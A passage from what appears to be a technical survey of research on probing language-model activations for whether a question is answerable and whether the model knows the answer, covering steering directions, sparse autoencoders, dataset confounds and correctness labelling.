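Lavi and colleagues (EACL, March 2026) studied the middle layers instead, using Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They prompted both models to reply "unanswerable" if the passage didn't contain the answer. They took activations from the few formatting tokens between the user's question and the model's reply. At each layer and position, they used the difference between the mean activations for unanswerable and answerable questions as one candidate direction.

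To choose among the candidates, they added each one to the model's activations on a validation set and measured how much it encouraged the model to decline. Both models split "unanswerable" into several tokens, the first of which is "un". If $p_i$ is the probability that the model's reply to example $i$ starts with "un" after the addition, the score of a candidate $v$ over $K$ examples is

$$\psi(v) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log\frac{p_i}{1 - p_i}$$

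An example contributes 0 if "un" is as likely as all other tokens combined, and about 2.2 if the probability of "un" is 0.9. Lavi and colleagues kept the candidate with the highest score. For Llama, this was at layer 16 of 32 and the last position before the reply for every dataset. For Gemma, it was always at layer 26 or 27 of 48.

To classify a new question, they projected its activation onto the chosen direction and flagged the question as unanswerable if the result exceeded a threshold. They tested this on SQuAD 2.0, the rebuilt versions of Natural Questions and MuSiQue, and RepLiQA, whose documents were specially written about things that appear nowhere on the web. They drew 4,000 examples from each dataset, half of them unanswerable, and kept 2,000 for testing.

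When the direction came from the same dataset as the test questions, its average F1 over both classes was 83.7 for Llama and 82.4 for Gemma, compared with 86.5 and 87.8 for a logistic-regression probe. The direction's best result was 96.4, for Llama on RepLiQA. A model can't answer questions about RepLiQA's documents from memory, only from the passage, so answerability and model knowledge nearly coincide on this dataset and a probe for either would score well.

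The table shows how Llama's directions performed on other datasets. The first number in each cell is the score with the threshold from the direction's own dataset, and the second is the score with a threshold recalibrated on labelled examples from the test dataset. A perfect classifier would score 100.

| Direction from | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on RepLiQA | Tested on Natural Questions | Tested on MuSiQue |
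|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 83 | 92, 91 | 76, 77 | 49, 77 |
| RepLiQA | 81, 81 | 96 | 76, 78 | 52, 75 |
| Natural Questions | 80, 80 | 91, 91 | 79 | 57, 58 |
| MuSiQue | 51, 83 | 65, 91 | 57, 77 | 77 |

Transfer among the first three datasets was good even with the original thresholds, but transfer to and from MuSiQue was poor until Lavi and colleagues changed the threshold. The change raised the share of unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions that the MuSiQue direction detected from 18.5% to 78.1%. The direction already ranked the questions well, but the scores as a whole had shifted, possibly because MuSiQue's contexts contain several paragraphs rather than one. Transfer from Natural Questions to MuSiQue was an exception. Recalibration barely helped Llama there, although Gemma reached 74.

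As noted earlier, recall fell much less for these directions than for logistic regression when the dataset changed, but a fuller comparison is more mixed. Without recalibration, for each model, the direction was significantly more accurate in 7 of the 12 pairings of different datasets, and logistic regression transferred better to MuSiQue. With recalibration, the direction did better in 11 pairings for Llama and 10 for Gemma. But Lavi and colleagues recalibrated only the direction. A new threshold might have helped logistic regression just as much, so the recalibrated results don't show that its direction is worse.

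They also tested the directions on questions without a passage. On SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions include philosophical and subjective ones, F1 after recalibration was 71 to 79. On CREPE, a set of questions from online forums, some with false presuppositions, it was only 59 to 62. The SelfAware result should be treated with caution, because most of the labels can be predicted from the wording of the questions alone.

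### Answerability or the decision to decline

Adding the direction made the models decline nearly every question. After subtracting it, they declined 19.4% of the unanswerable questions and 2% of the answerable ones. This remaining difference suggests that the models also use other information, or that a larger subtraction was needed to remove the direction's influence.

Like the way Lavi and colleagues selected the direction, their prompts give a reason to doubt that it encodes answerability. They instructed the model in every prompt to reply "unanswerable" when appropriate, and they read the activations just before the reply. Part of the difference between the two averages could therefore reflect what the model was about to write.

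Slobodkin and colleagues' probes worked almost as well with the plain prompt, when the models were mostly about to give an answer, so the probes can't have relied mainly on signs that a model was about to reply "unanswerable". But they came from a different layer of different models, so they don't show what Lavi and colleagues' directions encode. A more direct test would be to derive a direction from plain prompts and then check whether it changes how often the model declines to answer.

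### Wrong labels among the errors

Lavi and colleagues examined 100 questions that their method had misclassified, 25 answerable and 25 unanswerable from each of SQuAD 2.0 and Natural Questions. They judged that 26 of the labels were wrong.

| Judgement | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| The direction was wrong | 34 | 19 |
| The label was wrong | 8 | 18 |
| The passage held the answer without clearly connecting it to the question | 3 | 9 |
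| Unclear grammar or a typing error | 2 | 4 |
| The passage made sense only with its title | 3 | 0 |

One example from Natural Questions pairs a query about where the ileum is in the body with a passage describing it as the third and final part of the small intestine. This looks like an answer, but the dataset labels the pair "unanswerable", which shows the weakness of choosing unmarked paragraphs automatically.

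The share of wrong labels among all examples is lower than 26%, because an accurate classifier will disagree with wrong labels, which concentrates them among its apparent errors. The direction misclassified about a fifth of the Natural Questions test examples, and 36% of the errors that Lavi and colleagues examined there had wrong labels, so around 7% of all labels in that dataset are wrong. The same calculation gives about 3% for SQuAD 2.0. These are rough estimates from 50 examples each, and they leave out wrong labels that the direction agreed with. Still, with this many wrong labels, a difference of two or three points between probes on Natural Questions is hard to interpret.

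Some of the other disagreements arise because the target is not fully stated. One SQuAD 2.0 question asks what else Southampton manufactures besides cars. The passage lists the industries of "the city", but the city is named only in the article's title. The prompts didn't include titles, so the question is answerable from the article but arguably not from the prompt.

### Features found without labels

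A probe trained on labels may learn any incidental difference between the labeled groups. Sparse autoencoders might avoid this problem because they are trained without labels, by learning to rebuild each activation from only a few features. If the features correspond to concepts, one of them might be active whenever a question lacks an answer, whatever the subject.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked in Gemma 2 for a feature that predicts whether a passage contains the answer, using existing sparse autoencoders with about 131,000 features each. They took 2,000 examples from SQuAD 2.0 and measured how well each feature alone predicted the label. The best feature was correct on about 80% of new SQuAD questions, compared with about 90% for a linear probe on the full activation. They then tested the best features and the linear probe on four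 other datasets.

| Dataset | Example of an unanswerable question | Result at layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| IDK | Where was the arrest? (The passage mentions an arrest but no place.) | A few features matched the linear probe |
| BoolQ | A yes/no question with a passage from a similar but different example | The features did badly |
| Equations | $n \times t$, given only $n$ and $u$ | The probe and several features did well |
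| Celebrities | The age of a person with an invented name | A few features did well, but the probe did badly |

At layer 20, most of these results were worse. Yet for each dataset, Heindrich and colleagues found a single feature with over 80% accuracy by searching on that dataset directly. The search on SQuAD had therefore missed useful features. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it did not beat the best single feature.

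The linear probe's accuracy on the other datasets also varied a lot when Heindrich and colleagues trained it ten times on different samples of SQuAD, although the ten directions were very similar. They kept each probe's original threshold, so part of the variation could come from a shift in scores like the one Lavi and colleagues corrected by recalibrating. AUROCs don't depend on a threshold, so they would help to determine how much of the variation comes from such a shift.

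Unlike the other three datasets, the celebrity dataset is closer to a test of model knowledge than of answerability from a passage, by the definitions used here. In each prompt, the writer mentions seeing an article about an actor and asks whether the model knows the actor's age. The "answerable" examples name well-known film actors such as Gerard Butler. For the others, Heindrich and colleagues combined common first names and surnames at random. The text never gives an age, so a correct answer has to come from the model's memory. The linear probe trained on SQuAD did badly on this dataset, as we would expect if it had learned to detect whether a passage contains an answer. This result is only suggestive, because the labels record whether the name is famous, not whether Gemma 2 knows the person's age.

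### What the model remembers

A probe that predicts passage labels well on several datasets is evidence that a model's activations carry information about whether a passage answers a question. If changing the activations along the probe's direction also changes how often the model declines to answer, the model probably uses some of that information, though there are doubts about what the direction encodes.

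Neither result is evidence that the model represents the limits of its own knowledge. Suppose one model remembers that Yersin discovered *Y. pestis* and another doesn't. Given the paragraph about the Black Death, a perfect probe for passage answerability should flag the question as unanswerable in both models, because it detects a judgement that a model could make equally well for any other reader.

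Steering doesn't change this, because the prompt's instruction was to decline based on the passage. A model that can recall Yersin should still reply "unanswerable" if it follows that instruction. Steering that makes the model decline more often changes how it carries out a task about the passage.

A side experiment by Slobodkin and colleagues suggests that the difference between answerability and model knowledge matters in practice. They told models to decline if the passage doesn't provide an answer, if there is no correct answer, or if "you don't know the answer", and compared the three wordings. They scored the replies against the passage labels, using 400 questions from each dataset. The "don't know" wording scored lowest for all three models on all three datasets. With Flan-T5-xxl on SQuAD 2.0, for example, 60.5% of replies were correct with that wording, compared with 85% when the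 instruction mentioned the passage.

One possible reason is that a model that remembers an answer can follow the "don't know" instruction by giving that answer and still be marked wrong, because the correct response according to the label is to decline. But each instruction also required a different reply ("unanswerable", "N/A" or "IDK"), and the models may have been less used to writing "IDK".

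## Labels that record whether anyone knows the answer

Adding the right paragraph to a prompt can make an unanswerable question answerable. Researchers who want questions that no added paragraph would make answerable have mostly used two 2023 datasets, SelfAware and KUQ ("Known-Unknown Questions"). Both label a question by whether people have an agreed answer to it.

### Quiz questions and open questions

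In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) collected 2,858 questions for their SelfAware dataset from sites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks. Three annotators, who could use search engines, judged each question independently, and Yin and colleagues kept the 1,032 that all three considered unanswerable. For the answerable class, they used a sentence-similarity model to choose the 2,337 questions closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones from SQuAD, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, three large sets of factual questions with reference answers.

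In *Knowledge of Knowledge*, Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers to write the unanswerable questions for KUQ. Each worker received a category with examples, wrote a question and explained why nobody knows the answer. Three workers then voted on the category. This produced 3,437 "unknown" questions. The researchers matched them with 3,447 "known" ones from the same three factual sets, again by similarity in meaning.

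The two datasets cover a wide range of questions. The shares for SelfAware come from a sample of 100 questions that Yin and colleagues sorted by hand.

| Dataset | Category | Share of unanswerable questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfAware | Completely subjective | 27% | Would you rather be shot into space or explore the deep sea? |
| SelfAware | No scientific consensus | 25% | Are we alone in the universe? |
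| SelfAware | Philosophical | 23% | How come god was born from nothingness? |
| SelfAware | Imagination | 15% | What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050? |
| SelfAware | Too many variables | 10% | How long will John's money last if he spends 3 or 5 dollars a week? |
| KUQ | Controversial | 20% | How do you describe happiness? |
| KUQ | Future | 19% | What will be the top performing stock in 10 years? |
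| KUQ | Ambiguous | 17% | What is the exact weight of a watermelon? |
| KUQ | Counterfactual | 17% | What would have happened if the US had lost its war of independence? |
| KUQ | False assumption | 15% | Which city would hold the next Olympics if Detroit hadn't been elected? |
| KUQ | Unsolved problem | 13% | Is there a physics theory that can explain everything? |

In KUQ, "nobody knows" clearly fits only the future and unsolved questions, which make up about a third of the unknown class. The question about a watermelon's weight could be answered with a scale if it specified which watermelon. The question about John's money leaves a quantity unspecified, much like the school problem without Adam's score. Most people could say whether they would rather go to space or to the bottom of the sea, though they wouldn't all agree. A probe trained on the whole unanswerable class might learn to detect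 any of these properties, or a mixture of them.

GPT-4, the strongest model Yin and colleagues tested, answered only about 43% of the answerable questions correctly. They had reasoned that models should know the answers because models learn from Wikipedia, which contains them. One likely reason for the low score is that 64% of the answerable questions come from SQuAD, whose writers each had a paragraph in front of them, so some of the questions are hard to interpret without it.

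### When the label is also a genre

Matching the questions by meaning did little to make the two classes read alike. The similarity model could choose only from factual questions, so it might match a question about alien life with one about a planet or a telescope. Factual questions usually ask for a name, a date or a place. People posting on Quora, or told to write something unanswerable, ask what will happen, what would have happened or what something means. A probe can therefore separate the classes by genre without detecting whether an answer exists.

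A text-only baseline, a classifier given only the words of the question, measures how well genre alone predicts the label. A common version, TF-IDF, represents a question by the words it contains, ignoring their order and giving more weight to words that are rare across the dataset. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, a TF-IDF classifier reached an AUROC of 0.94 on both SelfAware and KUQ, higher than the 0.87 Wagner got from a smaller sample of SelfAware.

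The same classifier, trained on either dataset, scored 0.89 to 0.91 on the other. Because a list of words transfers this well, good transfer between these datasets is weaker evidence than usual that a probe has learned something general. Amayuelas and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on KUQ to express uncertainty about unknown questions and found that the models also did better on SelfAware, where the 13-billion-parameter chat model's F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.74. They took this as evidence of generalisation. It may be, but the evidence is weaker because a model that had only learned to express doubt about a certain genre of question would also have improved.

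### Six models and three reasons for having no answer

*Knowing When Not to Answer* directly compares known-unknown questions with the other kinds of unanswerable question. The researchers used six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters: two Qwen models, two Gemma models, Ministral 3 8B and Granite 4.1 8B. They took about 600 questions, half of them unanswerable, from each of six datasets, two for each kind of unanswerable question. From KUQ they took only the future, unsolved, controversial and counterfactual categories.

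A separate logistic-regression probe was trained for each model and dataset on the last token of the prompt. Each probe was then applied to the other five datasets with no adjustment, even to the scaling of the activations.

| Ground | Datasets | Text-only baseline | Transfer between the two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question omits something | SUM and UMWP (maths problems) | 0.24 on SUM | 0.77 to 0.97 |
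| The passage omits something | SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue | 0.48 on MuSiQue | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| Nobody knows | SelfAware and KUQ | 0.94 on both | 0.66 to 0.81, after removing what the words predict |

The probes all did well on held-out questions from the dataset they were trained on. Each model's AUROC, averaged over the four datasets in the first round of tests (all but MuSiQue and KUQ), was between 0.94 and 0.98. With shuffled labels the probes scored 0.47 to 0.52, so they weren't simply fitting noise.

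The text-only baselines differ widely across the three grounds. SUM consists of pairs of maths problems in which a small edit makes one version unanswerable, and the classifier's 0.24 is well below chance. This is probably because the two versions share nearly all their words, so if the answerable one is in the training set, the classifier will tend to label the other answerable too. The probes faced the same difficulty and still did well, so on SUM they must have used more than vocabulary. On SelfAware, where words alone give 0.94, a probe's AUROC of 0.995 is much weaker evidence of that.

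Transfer across grounds was erratic. Between maths problems and passages, AUROCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.94 in the first round. After the researchers added MuSiQue and KUQ and reselected the layers, the range widened to 0.38–0.94 between maths and SQuAD 2.0, and was 0.17–0.90 between maths and MuSiQue. Probes trained on SelfAware scored close to chance on SUM in every model, at 0.46–0.57.

Before the first run, the researchers decided to conclude that the grounds have separate representations if average transfer was at most 0.65, or at least 0.20 below the average within datasets. Four of the six models met this rule, two of them narrowly. But the rule averages over all pairs of datasets, including pairs that match maths problems with passages, so meeting it is little evidence about known-unknown questions in particular. The failure to transfer from SelfAware to SUM does concern those questions.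 It could mean that models represent "nobody knows" separately from "something is missing", or that the SelfAware probe relied on words that don't distinguish one version of a maths problem from the other.

### Subtracting what the words predict

To tell these explanations apart, the researchers tried to remove the influence of vocabulary from the activations:

1. Turn each question $q$ into a list of word weights $t(q)$, using TF-IDF.
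2. On the training questions only, fit a map $f$ that predicts the model's activation $h(q)$ from $t(q)$.
3. Subtract the prediction from the activation of every question, including the test questions.
4. Train and test the probe on the remainder, $r(q) = h(q) - f(t(q))$.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the map predicts $(3, 1)$ for a question that contains "will" and "2050". If the actual activation is $(3, 4)$, the remainder after subtracting the prediction is $(0, 3)$. The map predicted the first number exactly from the words, so the probe can no longer use it.

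After this subtraction, probes on SelfAware still reached 0.81 to 0.92. The classes were also still separable, at 0.98 to 0.99, on the questions that the text classifier got wrong. So the activations contain information about the label that word counts don't.

That information could still be about genre. TF-IDF ignores word order and tone, and a language model can probably recognise a philosophical musing without any particular word. The subtraction may also remove some information about whether an answer exists, because a question about the future normally has to use words about the future. The researchers accept that the method reduces the confound without eliminating it, and that settling the matter would need known-unknown questions with the same vocabulary as answerable ones.

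The effect on transfer was more surprising. In the table below, "maths" is the average over SUM and UMWP.

| Model | SelfAware to SUM, before | SelfAware to SUM, after | SelfAware and KUQ, after | SelfAware to maths, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
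| Ministral 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

With the word-related part removed, the SelfAware probe worked moderately well on maths problems in three models, although it was not trained on maths. In those models, much of the apparent separation came from vocabulary.

If "nobody knows" had its own representation, a SelfAware probe should transfer better to KUQ than to maths. The last two columns compare the two. In both Gemma models, the probe transferred better to maths. In three of the other four, it transferred better to KUQ, but only by about 0.02. Only Granite had a clear gap in the expected direction. The researchers' original rule compared KUQ transfer after the subtraction with maths transfer before it, and all six models passed. They report that result but add the fairer comparison, which changes the conclusion.

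### Layers and coordinates

The results also depend on the layer. The researchers used one layer per model, the one where probes did best on average within datasets. Adding MuSiQue and KUQ changed this choice in three models. For Qwen 3.5 9B it moved from layer 20 to layer 29, and transfer from KUQ to SUM dropped from 0.68 to 0.52. For Granite it moved from layer 26 to layer 31, and transfer dropped from 0.71 to 0.59. In both models, the earlier layer showed some transfer from known-unknowns to maths, which almost disappeared at the later layer. When the researchers chose each probe's layer using only its training dataset, all six models met the original rule for separate representations.

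The researchers also looked for a separate direction by measuring angles. They computed the difference of means for each ground and compared the angles between the resulting directions. In the raw activations of all six models, the known-unknown direction was 5 to 16 degrees further from the maths and passage directions than those two were from each other.

The angle between two directions depends on the scale of each coordinate, and a few coordinates of a language model's activations often vary far more than the rest. For example, the directions $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ are about 11 degrees apart. If the first coordinate varies ten times as much as the second across all questions, dividing it by ten makes the two vary equally. The directions become $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which are 90 degrees apart. Whitening rescales all the coordinates in this way and also removes the correlations between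 them.

After whitening, the extra angle was not significantly above zero in any model, and in three models it was significantly negative. Neither the raw nor the whitened coordinates are obviously the right ones to use. Using MuSiQue instead of SQuAD 2.0 as the passage dataset also reversed the raw result for both Gemma models.

The researchers conclude that probes transfer robustly within a ground, and they make no claim about separation between grounds. This seems right. There is also some evidence for a shared component. The directions that Lavi and colleagues derived from passages alone did reasonably well on SelfAware after recalibration, and they can't reflect SelfAware vocabulary learned from those passages.

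The practical results were also mixed. The researchers used the probe as a gate that made the model decline to answer when the probe's score crossed a threshold. Across the four smaller models, the gate raised the share of correct behaviour on single questions by 0.15 to 0.21, but a one-line instruction to abstain outperformed the gate by 0.05 to 0.09. In conversations, the gate instead prompted the model to ask a clarifying question. This significantly improved final answers in two of the four models and made them worse in one.

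### Both classes from one forum

A simpler way to control for genre is to take both classes of question from the same source. All the questions in CREPE come from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and annotators marked about a quarter of them as containing a false presupposition. Wagner tested his five models on 500 questions of each kind. A text-only classifier scored 0.59, while logistic-regression probes scored 0.69 to 0.73 and difference-of-means probes 0.74 to 0.78.

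A probe trained on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE without retraining. Vocabulary helps little on CREPE, so this result is better evidence than any score on SelfAware that such a probe detects something besides genre.

The probes had scored 0.97 to 0.99 on SelfAware, so much of that performance depends on the dataset. Genre probably accounts for a good part of the drop, but CREPE is also a harder test. A model usually has to know the relevant fact to notice that a question assumes something false, so its knowledge affects the score. A reference work can often correct a false presupposition, so CREPE can't show whether a probe detects that nobody knows an answer.

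Even so, a probe of this quality can be useful. When Wagner told Llama 3.1 8B to point out false assumptions, it objected to 74% of the questions that had one and 57% of those that didn't. He then gave this instruction only for the 35% of questions the probe scored as most doubtful. The model objected to 42% of all the questions with a false assumption and 14% of all those without one, compared with 26% and 20% when he picked the same number of questions at random.

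### A model that declines the wrong questions

An informal experiment in a 2026 blog post shows how a result on SelfAware can seem to support a stronger conclusion than it does. The experimenter gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct every question in SelfAware, stored the last prompt token's activation at each of the 32 layers, and trained a logistic-regression probe for each layer. A second model, Qwen 2.5 3B, judged whether each reply answered the question or declined to.

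By about layer 15, the probe distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so chance is 50% even if the classes differ in size. The model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions. The post interprets this gap as evidence that the model represents answerability well but often fails to act on it.

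The post also reports how far each group of questions lay along the difference-of-means direction for answerability, where higher means more answerable:

| Question | Reply | Number | Mean projection | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Declined | 641 | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Answerable | Answered | 1,696 | 1.43 | 1.11 |
| Unanswerable | Declined | 252 | −1.47 | 1.24 |
| Unanswerable | Answered | 780 | −1.82 | 1.05 |

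Llama declined 27% of SelfAware's answerable questions, slightly more than the share of unanswerable ones it declined. Treating each refusal as a prediction that the question is unanswerable gives a balanced accuracy of 48.5%, which is about chance, so whether Llama declined had little to do with SelfAware's label.

The model may have declined when it couldn't recall a fact. If so, the first two rows compare questions whose answers it lacked with questions whose answers it mostly had. Their mean projections are almost the same, at 1.56 and 1.43. If the projections in both groups are roughly normally distributed, the direction would separate the groups with an AUROC of only about 0.54, with the declined questions looking slightly *more* answerable. This fits Wagner's finding that an answerability probe gives similar scores to questions a model gets right and questions it gets wrong. It suggests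 that the direction carries little information about what Llama knows.

It only suggests this, because declining is an imperfect stand-in for not knowing. A cautious model may decline a question it could have answered, especially a SQuAD question that is vague without its paragraph. More importantly, a model often answers when it doesn't know. The experimenter called the answered group "correct" without checking the answers. In Wagner's sample of SelfAware, the same model correctly answered 42% of the answerable questions. If that rate held here, where the model answered 73% of them, at least four in ten of its answers would have been wrong. This is a rough estimate because the prompts differed, but the "answered" row clearly mixes facts Llama knows with facts it doesn't, which could hide a real difference in projection between the two.

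The experiment also covers only one model and has no text-only baseline. Since words alone do so well on SelfAware, the 97.4% doesn't show how much the activations add. The judge is a small model, and the experimenter checked only 15 of its verdicts by hand. All 15 were right, but the error rate could still be as high as about 18%. Errors at that rate could account for a large part of the 641 answerable questions that Llama supposedly declined.

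The label for failure is also doubtful. The post counts all 780 answered questions in the last row as hallucinations, and its writer was surprised that these looked more unanswerable than the ones the model declined. But about half of SelfAware's unanswerable questions are subjective or philosophical. A model that answers "Would you rather be shot into space or explore the deep sea?" by discussing both options hasn't made anything up. Such questions are also unlike quiz questions, so a direction that partly tracks genre would place them far towards the unanswerable end.

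### Controls for a "nobody knows" claim

If a probe predicts these labels well, the result can support the claim that the model's activations carry information about whether a question is the kind people can't settle. As with passage labels, the result isn't evidence about the model's own knowledge.

Even that claim needs a text-only baseline on the same training and test questions. The probe's margin over the baseline matters more than its score, and its performance on the questions the baseline gets wrong is also worth reporting. TF-IDF misses tone and word order, so a stronger text classifier would be a fairer comparison. Results for each category would show whether a probe detects unsolved problems or mainly matters of taste. To claim a separate direction for "nobody knows", a researcher would also need to show that it holds up when the layer, coordinates or comparison dataset changes,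 which the evidence so far does not show.

The most useful control would be a dataset in which answerable and unanswerable questions have the same wording. For example, "In what year was he born?" has an agreed answer for Darwin but not for Geoffrey Chaucer. The dataset would need medieval people whose birth years are on record, such as Edward III, born in 1312, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the Middle Ages. It could also include people like Yokozuna, whose birth year is easy to look up but unknown to some models. Annotators would still have to agree on what counts as an answer, since historians put Chaucer's birth in the early 1340s and some readers would accept that.

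## Labels that record whether the model answered correctly

Labels about passages or about human knowledge are the same for every model. To find out whether a particular model knows an answer, researchers have to ask it. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect questions that have reference answers.
2. Run the model over each prompt and store the activation of the last token.
3. Let the model generate an answer.
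4. Compare the answer with the reference, and record 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
5. Train a probe to predict this label from the stored activation.

An activation stored before the model answers can reflect the question and whatever the model recalled while reading it, but not the answer. *HARISSA* (2026), a study of language models that run locally, found that the activation after the answer predicts correctness better, because it also reflects what the model wrote. A probe on that later activation is useful for checking answers, but it can succeed by judging the answer rather than by detecting whether the model knew it.

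Steps 3 and 4 involve several choices, and each one changes what the probe learns to predict.

### One answer or many

Suppose a model is given the school problem about the four pupils, whose class is 145 points short. Its greedy answer is 255, the pupils' total, and five sampled answers are 145, 145, 130, 150 and 255. Researchers could label this question in at least four ways.

| Label | Rule | Value here |
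|---|---|---|
| Greedy success | The greedy answer is correct | 0 |
| Majority success | The most frequent sampled answer is correct | 1 |
| Any-correct success ("Pass@5") | At least one of the five samples is correct | 1 |
| Success rate | The share of samples that are correct | 0.4 |

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained separate probes to predict greedy success and majority success. On maths problems, the AUROCs for greedy and majority success were 0.84 and 0.76 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 0.79 and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 0.68 and 0.85 for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their suggestion that greedy success is generally easier to predict because greedy decoding involves no randomness is plausible, but it fits only the first of these three models.

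They also conclude that success or failure is easier to predict than the success rate, but their results don't establish this, because they measured the first with AUROC and the second with a rank correlation (0.40 to 0.64) on a different set of problems.

Generating a single greedy answer takes little compute, and repeating the experiment gives the same label. But a question that the model nearly always gets wrong then receives the same label as one where the right answer was almost as likely as the answer it gave. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, who used one greedy answer per question, list this among their limitations. A success rate distinguishes the two cases but requires generating many answers. Lugoloobi and colleagues had enough compute for 50 samples per question with their smaller models but only five with the largest, GPT-OSS-20B, so its success rates are much noisier.

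### Deciding which answers are correct

Unit tests can grade code automatically by running a program and checking its output, so any program that works passes, however it is written. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) labelled each coding task by whether the model's first program passed the task's unit tests. A linear probe on the last prompt token predicted the result with an average AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a baseline that used only prompt length.

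Labelling an answer written in ordinary language requires comparing it with a reference answer. Exact matching is the simplest method, but it rejects many correct answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and used a larger language model to judge them. They checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand. Exact matching accepted only 19 to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the type of question, while the judge accepted nearly all of them. At least 90% of the answers the judge accepted were correct.

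The totals they report suggest that they counted each distinct answer once, however often the model gave it. If so, rare wordings count as much as common ones, and exact matching would probably do better on greedy answers. Accuracy is also a poor way to assess a grader. In the same table, exact matching was at least 98% accurate because wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1.

Many studies use ROUGE-L instead, a score based on the longest run of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. If $m$ is the length of that run, the usual form combines the share of the answer's words and the share of the reference's words that it covers:

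$$P = \frac{m}{\text{words in answer}}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{\text{words in reference}}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose the reference is "1966" and the model writes "Yokozuna was born in the year 1966". Then $m = 1$, $P = 1/7$ and $R = 1$, so the score is 0.25. Published thresholds for a correct answer are mostly 0.3 or 0.5, so this correct answer fails at both. If the reference is "Edward III" and the model writes "Edward II", the score is 0.5. This wrong answer passes the 0.3 threshold, and it also passes the 0.5 threshold if a score equal to the threshold counts as correct.

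Such errors can change which methods look good. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) used a judge instead of ROUGE to re-evaluate several methods of detecting false answers, and the scores of one previously impressive method fell by more than 30%.

A judge needs instructions, and these can also go wrong. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, distinguish two criteria. An answer is faithful to the reference if the reference supports everything in it. It is factually correct if nothing in it contradicts the reference and it makes no false specific claim. With "1809" as the reference for Darwin's birth year, the criteria give these results:

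| Answer | Faithful to the reference | Factually correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1809 | Yes | Yes |
| 1809, in Shrewsbury | No | Yes |
| 1809, in London | No | No |
| 1812 | No | No |

Darwin was born in Shrewsbury, so a judge that applies the faithfulness criterion penalises a true detail. Valjakka and colleagues had one person label 900 answers from three models for factual correctness and a second person label 300 of them. The two people agreed well, but all the automated methods agreed with the human labels substantially less. Changing the criterion in the judge's prompt from faithfulness to factual correctness improved agreement for most combinations of judge and model.

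A study of what a model knows should grade only the part of the response that answers the question. A model that writes "1809, in London" when asked for Darwin's birth year knows the year, but its answer fails both criteria. Asking for short answers or putting example answers in the prompt mostly avoids this problem. Kadavath and colleagues used ten examples because they graded by comparing strings.

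### Questions without an answer, and models that decline

Questions without an answer have no reference answer to compare the model's response with. Researchers can leave these questions out, count every response to them as a failure, or count a response as a success if the model declines to answer.

| Question and response | Left out | Always a failure | Success if the model declines |
|---|---|---|---|
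| Darwin: "1809" | Success | Success | Success |
| Yokozuna: "1972" | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Yokozuna: "I don't know" | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| First Mars walk: "2040" | Not used | Failure | Failure |
| First Mars walk: "Nobody knows yet" | Not used | Failure | Success |

Only the first policy gives labels about model knowledge alone. The second counts unanswerable questions as failures, so a probe can lower its error by learning to detect them. The third puts Darwin's birth year and the Mars question in the same class whenever the model declines the Mars question. The label then records whether the model responded appropriately. Adding "decline when unsure" to the prompt would change the label, even though the model's knowledge would stay the same.

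Refusals of answerable questions are also hard to label. The table counts "I don't know" about Yokozuna as a failure, which is right if the target is whether the model supplies the answer, but this groups honest refusals with confident errors. *CHORD* (2026) uses a judge to sort answers into correct, hallucinated and declined before reducing them to two classes. This makes the judge less likely to mistake an admission of uncertainty for a factual error, and researchers can decide afterwards what to do with the refusals.

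The questions a model declines are probably the ones it is least sure of, so dropping all refusals leaves errors that are harder to predict and removes the most predictable failures from the probe's training data.

### The P(IK) classifier

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained their P(IK) classifier on labels that reflect how often the model answered each question correctly. They had the model answer each TriviaQA question 30 times at temperature 1. If 20 answers were correct, the training set got 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know".

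The classifier outputs a probability $\hat{y}$ for each question. With the standard cross-entropy loss, the 30 copies contribute

$$L(\hat{y}) = -20 \log \hat{y} - 10 \log(1 - \hat{y})$$

The derivative is zero when $20/\hat{y} = 10/(1 - \hat{y})$, which gives $\hat{y} = 2/3$. Training therefore pushes the prediction towards the model's actual success rate without a threshold. Kadavath and colleagues needed their 50% threshold only to compute AUROC.

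On new trivia questions, the classifier for the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864. Its probabilities were well calibrated, so about 70% of the model's answers would be correct on questions to which the classifier gave a 70% probability. The classifier was then applied to other tasks, and another version was trained on four of the five tasks.

| Test task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on all but GSM8K |
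|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
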